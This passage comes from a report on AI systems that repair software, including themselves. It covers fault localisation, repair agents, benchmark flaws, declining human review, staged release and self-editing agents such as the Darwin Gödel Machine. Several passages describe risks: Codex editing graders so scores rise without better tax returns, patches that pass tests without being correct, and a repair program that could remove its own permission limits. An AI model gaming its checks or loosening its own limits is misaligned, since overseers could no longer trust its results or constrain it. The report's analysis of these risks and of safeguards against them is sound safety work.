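On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code with a bug that human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every later turn too, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Users noticed the problem without needing a list of possible faults. But Anthropic at first found it hard to separate reports of declining quality from normal variation in feedback, and it took more than a week to confirm the cause. When Anthropic later repeated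 the code review with enough surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. Better models may therefore catch some of these faults before release.

After detecting an anomaly, a system still has to determine what it should do instead. After a crash, a repair program can at least aim for software that runs, but when a camera lens gets dirty, the system has no definition of a good enough image. Weyns and Andersson call this missing definition the evolution target. When people add a new goal, they supply the target themselves. For an anomaly, Weyns and Andersson would take it from the data sheet of a new software component, which lists the conditions the component can handle. The target would then depend partly on which components are available, and it may not match what users need. People also have to write the components. In the city example, the system can't clean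 up the cameras' images until someone adds a noise-removal module to its component catalogue.

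## How well does assisted repair work?

Few results have been published for level 1 systems, which draft changes to themselves for a person to apply. Most of the evidence comes from agents that repair other people's software. This evidence is relevant because an agent repairing its own harness would also locate the fault, generate candidate patches, test them and pass the best one to a person.

### From a failing test to a proposed patch

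The classic way to locate a fault is to run the tests and record which lines of code each one uses. A line is suspicious if the failing tests run it and most of the passing tests don't. The Ochiai formula, which comes from a zoologist's 1957 study of fish, turns this into a score between 0 and 1 for each line:

score = f / √((f + m) × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, m is the number of failing tests that don't run it, and p is the number of passing tests that run it.

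Suppose the invoice agent's date parser has ten tests. Two of them use dates like 04/17/2026 from the supplier that switched to month-first, and both fail. Of the eight that pass, two also use dates with slashes and six spell out the month.

| What the line does | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the date's text from the invoice | 2 | 8 | 2 / √(2 × 10) ≈ 0.45 |
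| Takes the number before the first slash as the day | 2 | 2 | 2 / √(2 × 4) ≈ 0.71 |
| Stops with an error because the month is above 12 | 2 | 0 | 2 / √(2 × 2) = 1 |
| Looks up the name of a month | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The third line gets the top score even though it works as its developer intended and the fault is in the second line. A repair program that starts with the highest-scoring line will therefore edit the third. The obvious edit is the fallback described earlier, which passes all ten tests but still misreads 04/03/2026.

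The next step is to generate candidate patches. GenProg, introduced in 2009, used a kind of artificial evolution. It deleted, copied and swapped lines of code, ran the tests on each variant, and bred new variants from those that passed the most tests. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. In 2015, MIT researchers re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the bugs. Many of the other patches deleted functionality.

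Facebook narrowed the search for repairs with two tools it announced in 2018. Getafix learned common repairs from engineers' past fixes, such as checking that a value exists before using it. For crashes in the company's apps, SapFix tried repairs of this kind or undid the change that had caused the crash. It then tested the results and sent those that passed to an engineer, who decided whether to use them.

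Language models removed two limits on these tools. GenProg needed a failing test to start from and SapFix needed a crash, and both could make only certain kinds of edit. An agent can start from a user's complaint in plain English, search for the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, and make any kind of edit. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) divides the work into preparing the repository, locating the fault, repairing it, validating the patch and selecting among patches. An agent doesn't have to take these steps in order. When a patch fails a test, the agent can read the error message and go back to locating the fault.

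### CodeMender

CodeMender, a security agent from Google DeepMind, does a lot of checking before a person sees a patch. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes how it finds the cause of a vulnerability using a debugger, a code browser and several kinds of program analysis, including fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it fail. In one case, the crash report pointed to a heap buffer overflow, in which a program reads or writes past the end of a block of memory, but the cause was in how the program kept track of XML elements while reading a file.

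After writing a patch, CodeMender tests it, and a language model compares the old and new code for accidental changes in behaviour. By October 2025, after six months of development, the agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. The 72 fixes are only the accepted ones, so calculating a success rate would also require the number of patches that reviewers or maintainers rejected.

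Google has since widened access to CodeMender and kept human review. In July 2026 it opened a preview to its cloud customers. In this version, the agent first attacks the software in a sandbox to prove a flaw is real, then drafts and tests a fix. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), developers must approve each patch before it enters the codebase. Google also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, so some bug reports now come with a patch. Google's engineers review these patches first, which *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes as a temporary measure for the beta phase. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that CodeMender was still in preview in November 2026, when Google added human checks on writing local files and running commands.

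Google's Chrome team runs a similar process at a larger scale. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* describes one agent that writes several candidate patches, another that picks the best, and a third that writes tests, before an engineer reviews the result. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). That total reflects better detection as well as faster repair, and it doesn't separate AI's patches from those that people wrote. Still, there has clearly been progress since the first attempts. In January 2024, Google (2024) reported that an early pipeline had fixed 15% of the bugs it targeted.

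### What benchmark scores measure

Benchmarks provide a success rate. SWE-bench, the best-known family, gives an agent a real issue from an open-source project and the code as it stood at the time. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), an issue counts as resolved only if the patch passes hidden tests that reveal the fault and doesn't break the tests that guard existing behaviour.

The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in October 2026, scored 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long software engineering tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that it also tied for first place on CWE-bench v1, a test of vulnerability repair, with 68%.

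OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some reject correct patches because the hidden tests check for details that the instructions never mention. Others accept incomplete patches because the tests check too little, which the engineers who reviewed the tasks considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, and those passes are poor evidence that its patches are correct. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

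### How a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the tests and correct if it does what the software's users and developers need. Let T be the inputs in the tests, X all the inputs the program might receive, p(x) the patched program's output and r(x) the right output:

plausible: p(x) = r(x) for every x in T

correct: p(x) = r(x) for every x in X

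For the date parser, T contains ten dates and X contains every date a supplier might send. A patch that is right on T but wrong elsewhere in X has overfitted its tests, as the fallback has.

Even the first condition assumes that the tests check the whole output, but many check only part of it. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes coverage gaps, where the tests don't run all the code the patch affects, from semantic blind spots, where the tests run the code but don't fully check what it's supposed to do. A test that only checks whether the parser returns a valid date has a semantic blind spot, because it passes even when the parser wrongly returns 4 March.

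When security patches overfit, they typically do so by discarding the input that triggered the fault. Such a patch can pass the usual test, which replays that input. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a manual audit of patches from three repair systems. Two of the systems produced a total of ten patches that prevented the fault but could silently discard or cut short malformed input. The third, CodeMechanic itself, did better, but only 17 of its 51 plausible patches were equivalent to the developers' repair.

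The estimated error rate depends heavily on the standard for judging patches, because a patch can differ from the developers' version and still be acceptable. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) recounts an evaluation of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 issues, which found that 29.6% of plausible patches behaved differently from the original fix. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a figure of 7.8% for plausible patches that were incorrect. *SecProbe* (2026) reports that an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing security patches incomplete.

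Assisted repair can do much worse on hard problems. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six complex vulnerabilities from real software to patch. Few of the patches blocked every known attack without wrongly changing the application's behaviour. Some added a check that satisfied the tests but left the cause of the vulnerability in place. The study can't establish a general failure rate, because it covered only six flaws, chosen for their complexity, and stronger models have appeared since. However, these are also the flaws where a bad patch does the most harm.

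### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Maintainers may reject a correct patch if it is hard to read or ignores their project's conventions. The evaluation group METR therefore asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, according to *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

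That estimate allows for inconsistent reviewing. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue.

The result probably understates what a current agent can do with a reviewer's help. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the code quality problems.

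Acceptance rates in real projects are often higher, but they are harder to interpret. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,105 closed pull requests in which agents tried to fix performance problems. Projects accepted 73% of those from Codex, Claude Code and Jules, 50% from Copilot, 42% from Cursor and 30% from Devin. The sender's relationship to the project made an even larger difference. Projects accepted 77% of fixes from an owner's account, but 3 of 48 (6%) from people with no previous association with the project.

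Many fixes had no independent judge. The person who ran the agent also merged its work for 81% of merged fixes from Codex, 95% from Cursor and 84% from Claude Code. An acceptance rate of 73% therefore largely measures how often developers keep work they asked for. They may be good judges of it, since they know what they wanted, but when the researchers re-ran rejected fixes, most of the claimed performance improvements failed.

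### When the number of patches doubles

Level 1 depends on people having time to read what the system proposes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

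The increase seems to have been real work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened across the whole company at once, so the data can't show whether AI caused it.

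The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but all pull requests per developer rose about 1.8 times. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are weaker evidence about faults that take months to surface, because nobody reverts a change until someone notices a problem, such as a bill queued for payment under the wrong date.

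Review changed far more than the revert rate did.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Over the same period, the company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests at the start, roughly 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and roughly 99 of them had none, a ninefold increase. The number with a written comment from a person also rose, from about 39 to 65, but reviewers couldn't keep up with the growth in pull requests.

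Unread patches matter because tests miss some faults. Suppose 100 patches a week pass their tests and 8 are wrong, the rate in the *SecProbe* sample. A reviewer who reads all 100 and catches three-quarters of the wrong ones lets 2 through. If the agents then send 200 patches a week and the reviewer still has time for only 100, the reviewer catches 6 of the 16 wrong patches and 10 get through, five times as many as before.

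The stable revert rate suggests that the company avoided anything so dramatic. Perhaps its AI reviewers caught faults in code that people no longer read, or the agents' patches improved during the study. Some faults may also not have been noticed yet. He and colleagues could not measure production incidents or how hard the code had become to maintain, so their data can't show which explanation is right. Automated review does have gaps, and it was among the checks that missed the Claude Code bug that made the agent forgetful.

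Open-source projects have less money and often less control over the contributions they receive. In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) reports a warning that coding tools are creating review work for maintainers whose projects lack reliable funding. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they are worth. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

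The decline in review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public AI repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the data by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific users account for most of it. The review rate for people who run fleets of agents fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI-written pull requests appeared in the data, so agents probably amplified an existing habit of skipping review.

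Filtering AI findings before they reach a person can reduce the work of reviewing them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. AI can also help people review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests to focus on. Deciding where to focus may matter more when there isn't time to read everything, because a patch to a payment system with few tests needs careful review much more than a spelling correction does.

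Human review is a real check where people read the patch and can reject it, as with CodeMender's early fixes. Approving a patch without reading it adds little to the tests. The system still counts as level 1, but in practice the tests determine which patches are accepted, and the people who designed them may have relied on a reviewer to catch what they missed. Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began to let software approve some pull requests, which made it clear that no person was checking them.

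## How can a system repair one of its parts without approval?

A level 2 system repairs one bounded part of itself without a person approving each repair. The basic design is older than language models. IBM expected large computer systems to become too complex for people to run, and *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed that such systems manage themselves. Each part would have a manager that repeats four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Engineers call this loop MAPE-K, where the K stands for the knowledge that the steps share.

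Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them. The system returns to the old version at once, then identifies the module that caused the fault from its logs and a map of the dependencies between modules. It sends a ticket to a developer, who fixes the module.

The loop needs a developer because the manager can't write code. It can only compare its diagnosis with a list of known patches, and if none fits, it alerts the developer. The loop therefore runs without the developer only for faults that somebody has already learned to repair. A language model removes this restriction because it can write a repair that no designer listed in advance. Li and colleagues also describe uses for language models in the other parts of the loop, which the table applies to the invoice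 agent.

| Part of the loop | In the invoice agent | What a language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Counts date errors for each supplier | Turns free-text logs into structured records |
| Analyse | Traces the errors to the date parser | Reads code and documentation to suggest a cause |
| Plan | Chooses a repair | Writes a new one |
| Execute | Installs the repair | Little, since ordinary deployment software does this well |
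| Knowledge | Holds old invoices and past repairs | Updates descriptions of the system from documents and feedback |

Much of what cloud companies call self-healing doesn't reach level 2. Restarting a crashed server, for example, restores the service but makes no lasting change to the system.

### Tax AI: a loop with engineers in it

People still approve repairs to Tax AI, the system that drafts returns for a network of accounting firms, although it can seem at first to be a level 2 system in daily use. According to 新智元's *OpenAI曝光“自进化”AI！6周准确率翻三倍，Bug全自己修* (2026), a Chinese press report, Tax AI raised its own accuracy from 25% to 86% in six weeks and fixed all its bugs itself. The two percentages come from OpenAI, but they measure something other than accuracy.

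People review groups of similar differences between Tax AI's drafts and the filed returns before any group becomes a repair task. A reviewed group then becomes a set of test cases, with the client's documents as the input and the correct figures as the expected output.

Srinivasan and colleagues follow one such group, the missing fair-rental days, through to a repair. Codex receives the test cases and a trace of each step from the client's documents to the filed return, then looks for the cause. The list of fields may omit rental days, or the software may have read the wrong document or put the right number in the wrong place. Codex edits the code, runs the tests for this fault, runs a broader set to check that nothing else has broken, and opens a pull request.

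Codex can change only a working copy of the relevant code. It can read the client's documents and the filed return but can't alter them, so it can't hide a fault that way. However, the working copy includes the tests and graders, and Codex may adjust a grader that counts harmless differences as errors. This is sometimes the right repair, but it can also raise the score without improving any tax returns, so someone needs to review these edits closely.

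For Tax AI, engineers review the pull request and decide what to release. Ambiguous cases go back to the product team, and accountants approve every final filing. OpenAI's post uses the phrase "close the loop" to mean turning a repeated correction into an engineering task. On the scale used here, Tax AI is at level 1. It would move to level 2 for this component if the company let any change to the component go live after passing both sets of tests.

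The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields correct rose from 25% to 86%. These figures put only loose limits on average accuracy. If 25% of returns reach the threshold, the average share of correct fields could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and if 86% reach it, anywhere from 65% to 97%. Average accuracy could have risen by only about one percentage point, if most returns moved from 74% correct to 76%.

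The real gain was probably much larger than that, since OpenAI reports even faster growth in the shares of returns that were 90% and 100% correct. Tax AI also handled harder returns as the season went on. But the figures don't show how much of the gain came from Codex. Engineers worked on the product throughout, and rental properties alone took about six weeks and substantial engineering oversight to reach 90% precision and recall.

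OpenAI also reports that Tax AI saves accountants about a third of their preparation time and raises throughput by about 50%. These are the same result, because an accountant who needs two-thirds of the time for each return can complete 1.5 times as many. The companies reporting the results are also closely connected. ITPro's *OpenAI hopes to automate IT and accounting with Thrive Holdings* notes that Thrive Capital, which set up Thrive Holdings, is a major investor in OpenAI.

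### Find, patch and validate for 143 hours

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, seven systems searched for security flaws and patched them for about 143 hours while developers had no access to the systems. They repaired other people's software, so the contest did not test self-evolution, but a level 2 system has to find flaws, patch them and validate the patches in much the same way.

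*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the contest from the systems' code and the organisers' records. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

A system usually began by finding an input that made a program crash, which proved it had a flaw. A language model looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program and tried the crashing input again, and most systems also ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model received the error message and tried again. Organisers later tested each patch on the crashing inputs that all seven teams had found, so a patch that blocked only one bad input could fail. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score.

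DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the systems identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 they found. Some early reports give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws before correcting the total to 63. All these figures combine the results of seven systems, so a company running only one should expect lower rates.

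DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, although the money also paid for seven systems to look for the same flaws.

Reliability mattered more than clever methods. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running. The systems in second and third place stopped partway through. Another generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system applying basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Any level 2 system has this weakness because it cannot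 change its own improver, so when the repair machinery breaks, a person has to fix it.

Patch accuracy also varied widely. Shellphish's patches were all correct, partly because its system filtered them strictly and fuzzed the patched program for five minutes before submission. Team Atlanta's accuracy was 83.8%, while two other teams had 31.7% and 23.3%. The more accurate systems tested patches on several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch.

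### What followed the contest

Ordinary coding agents soon improved on some of these results. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten agent-model combinations, using the versions available in February 2026. Each received the crashing inputs for the 63 planted flaws, so it only had to patch the flaws. The best combinations patched about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model.

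Of the patches that passed every automated check, 20% to 40% were still wrong. Some made a block of memory larger instead of correcting the calculation that overran it. Having another agent choose among three agents' patches helped, and on average this worked about as well as choosing among more. But the selector can't find a correct patch if all three are wrong.

The contest systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, of which the systems had patched 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that security engineers reproduced 27 issues before telling the projects about them. Some were not security problems. For example, the Apache POI project warns users to expect any kind of exception when it processes a document, so an input that causes one is not a vulnerability. A repair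 loop without people could have patched behaviour that the project intended.

*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. The paper presents a framework for running such systems on other machines. Using this framework, Team Atlanta's system found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. By March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects under a follow-up programme. DARPA had awarded $830,000 of the $1.4 million in prizes it set aside for this work.

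As the tools moved to real projects, people became involved in the repairs again. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, says that the Open Source Security Foundation, which now hosts the framework, will help check reports and patches before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI that assigned dozens of engineers to work with maintainers and produced 64 pull requests in its first week. This caution makes sense when a patch changes someone else's software. A company repairing its own agent can accept more risk because it chooses which component to expose to changes and can restore the old version itself.

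### Learning from a failed run

The easiest part for an agent to repair is often its harness, including its prompts, tools and skills (stored instructions for one kind of task). *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts changes to these parts as self-evolution only if they last and the system can keep making more of them.

A failed run is most useful when the agent later succeeds at the same task, because the difference between the two attempts shows what might have fixed the problem. *ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns this difference into a lasting change. Its agent works on data problems from 23 fields, including law, chemistry and economics. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, runs the tasks, and a second, GPT-5.4, carries out the evolution. Both models' weights stay fixed.

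Suppose the agent has to combine temperature readings in Celsius with others in Fahrenheit. Its first attempt fails, but its second succeeds after some edits. The system reruns the successful version from a clean start, in case it relied on something left over from the first attempt. It then isolates the edits made since the last confirmed failure. The decision to check units before combining data becomes a skill, and the code that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius becomes an "Operator", a reusable tool with defined inputs and outputs. The system bundles the two because the skill is of little use without the converter.

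The bundle must then pass two tests. With the new parts installed, the agent has to solve the original task again and actually use them. It must also do better on separate validation tasks. If Aᵣ is the set of skills and Operators after round r, Ã is the best candidate, and Q is the success rate on the validation tasks, then

Aᵣ₊₁ = Ã if Q(Ã) > Q(Aᵣ)

Aᵣ₊₁ = Aᵣ otherwise

If a candidate ties with the old version, the system keeps the old version. It also rejects any candidate that breaks a scientific rule, such as keeping units consistent, or exceeds the budget. No person approves the change at any step in the loop. ScienceClaw edits more than one kind of part, but it belongs at level 2 because its method of making and selecting changes stays fixed.

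Over seven rounds, the system submitted 161 candidates and kept 70. Its success rate on datasets it had not used for learning or selection rose from 77.7% to 91.3%. A frozen copy of the agent stayed at 77.7%, and the best competing method reached 87.5%. To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and compared scores on familiar and new datasets.

| What the researchers removed | Share of the gain that remained |
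|---|---|
| Linking skills and Operators in one bundle | 60% |
| Separate validation tasks | 59% |
| Replaying the original task | 55% |
| Scientific rules | 46% |

The checks and the stronger model both contributed much of the gain. When Qwen replaced GPT-5.4 in the evolution step, the success rate on new datasets rose by only 5.5 percentage points, instead of 13.6. Part of the larger gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4's knowledge, written down as skills that Qwen can use. These skills are still valuable because the smaller model can keep using them, but the larger gain is weaker evidence that an agent can repair itself using only what it already knows.

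Most repairs also helped only with similar work. Learning from one group of fields raised scores in that group by an average of 14.7 points, but in other groups by only 1.6. The success rate dipped slightly in the third round because a candidate can do better on the validation tasks without doing better on everything else. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that broader claims would need repeated runs.

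Wei and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which repairing code added to the benefit of repairing instructions. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, initially scored 29.9% on a test of spreadsheet tasks. Editing its skills raised the score to 66.2%. Revising the software around the model as well, including its output checks and its recovery from failed tool calls, raised it to 77.6%. Once the editable code includes the agent's own control loop, the system begins to resemble the level 3 agents in the next section.

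### Limiting the harm from a bad repair

Any set of tests will miss some bad repairs. Repair without approval is therefore tolerable only if a bad repair can do little harm before the system or a person reverses it. Staged release limits how many cases the repair affects at first, and bounded permissions limit what the repair program can touch.

The system usually tests a repair in a sandbox first. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes treating every AI-written repair as untrusted code. The repair runs in a copy of the live system, and software predicts how much of the real system it could damage. It goes live only if confidence that it can be reversed passes a threshold, θ. Operators control how much the system does without them by setting θ.

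In the next stage, the new version runs alongside the old one on real work, but only the old version's output is used. Kephart and Chess suggested something similar, testing new components beside trusted ones, because no test environment could match a large live system. Comparing the versions shows where they disagree, but the system needs another way to establish which is correct. In the invoice agent's case, the flawed fallback patch gives a different result only for the 18 April dates that stopped the old parser, so the comparison makes it look like a pure improvement. A correct patch, which reads every date from this supplier with the month first, also changes the 11 misread dates. A rule that rejected any patch for changing dates the old parser could read would therefore block the correct patch and accept the flawed one.

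If the patch passes, it handles a small share of real cases before handling all of them. Suppose the company processes 10,000 invoices a day and sends 5% of them, or 500, through the new parser. If the patch causes a visible failure in a fraction p of invoices, the chance of no visible failures in n invoices is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2%, the company needs 228 invoices for a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure, which takes about 11 hours. With p = 0.1%, it needs 4,603 invoices, which takes more than nine days.

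Releasing the first patch to everyone would cause 200 failures a day, compared with 10 a day at the 5% stage. For the rarer fault, the company has to weigh nine days of delay against 10 failures a day after a full release. During the delay, the other 95% of invoices still go through the old, faulty parser. In practice the company would have to wait longer, because working software also fails occasionally and one failure doesn't prove that the patch is bad. A misread date causes no visible failure, so it can pass through every stage unless someone checks the dates.

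Permissions are useful because they don't depend on detecting the fault. *AOI* (2026) divides cloud repair among three roles. An observer can't run commands, a probe can investigate but not change anything, and an executor can run only commands on an approved list. This is more reliable than prompting the model to be careful, because a confused model may not follow the prompt. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites a safety analysis which found that agents can lose track of the situation when one failure causes others, and may then issue commands that make things worse. The paper also describes designs in which ordinary software with fixed rules checks what the model proposes before anything changes.

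The invoice agent's repair program might be allowed to read the logs and edit the parser, but not to access the payment system or the old invoices used for testing. A bad parser could still send a wrong due date to the payment system, since supplying due dates is the parser's job. The company could hold payments from the trial group for a day while staff check a sample of the dates. It should also prevent the repair program from changing its own code and permissions, or the program could remove the limits that make its unapproved repairs acceptable.

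## What happens when an agent edits its own code?

A level 3 agent edits its own code, which a level 2 repair program can't do. An agent that can fix other people's programs already has most of the skills this requires, but it can also break itself. If it damages its file-editing tool, for example, it can't make the edits needed to repair the tool.

### Early self-editing programs

EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could write, change and test its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recall Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that much of EURISKO's success depended on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules. In this report's terms, the program had an improver, but a person did most of the evaluation. Self-modifying programs of that period also had to search through low-level code or raw numbers, where very few changes are useful. A language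 model narrows the search because it can read a harness and propose a change that at least makes sense.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues applied language models to the problem in STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. STOP starts with a simple improver, a program that uses a language model to produce better versions of a piece of code. It then gives the improver its own code to work on:

Impₜ₊₁ = Impₜ(Impₜ)

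STOP scores each new improver by the quality of the solutions it produces for other tasks, a measure the developers call meta-utility. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li et al.) classes STOP as a partial case of recursive self-design because it edits only the improver's code.

Gödel Agent, which Yin, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses one program both to do tasks and to rewrite itself. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Its developers tested it on reading, mathematics and science questions, and followed one series of changes for 30 steps. It doesn't keep an archive of earlier versions from which it could try a different path.

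SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), is closer to the systems that followed. A single agent solves coding problems and edits its own codebase, always building on the best version so far. This is a form of hill climbing and can get stuck. For example, a new search tool might lower the agent's score at first because the rest of the harness doesn't use it well yet. A system that builds only on its best version would never build on the version with that tool, even if a second edit could have made the tool useful.

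### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test where Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof, and it keeps old versions so that a bad change doesn't end the search. Zhang and colleagues started it with one deliberately simple agent. The agent ran on a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files.

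This agent is the first entry in an archive. In each round, a formula picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σwⱼ

Here αᵢ is the share of benchmark tasks that agent i solved, nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code, and pᵢ is its chance of selection. The sum runs over all the eligible agents. For an archive with only three agents, the formula gives these chances:

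| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight wᵢ | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.500 × 1/5 = 0.100 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 × 1 = 0.269 | 68% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.047 × 1/2 = 0.024 | 6% |

Agent A has the best score, but the formula gives B a higher chance of being selected because nobody yet knows what B's children would be like. Even C is selected about once in every 17 draws.

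The next step is self-modification. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer. The parent implements the request in its own codebase, which produces a child. The prompt for o1 also includes the hidden tests for the failed task, so o1 could in principle have suggested a change that encoded the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found no sign of this.

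The child then attempts 10 coding tasks. If it shows it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350.

A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent. This lets the system build on changes that look bad at first. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored lower than their own parents.

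### What produced the gain

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. The model was the same at the beginning and the end, so the whole gain came from the harness. The successful agents could view selected lines of a file and replace an exact piece of text, whereas the first agent had to rewrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best one. The details of the code mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues point out that two agents in the run tried to add finer-grained editing, but one scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

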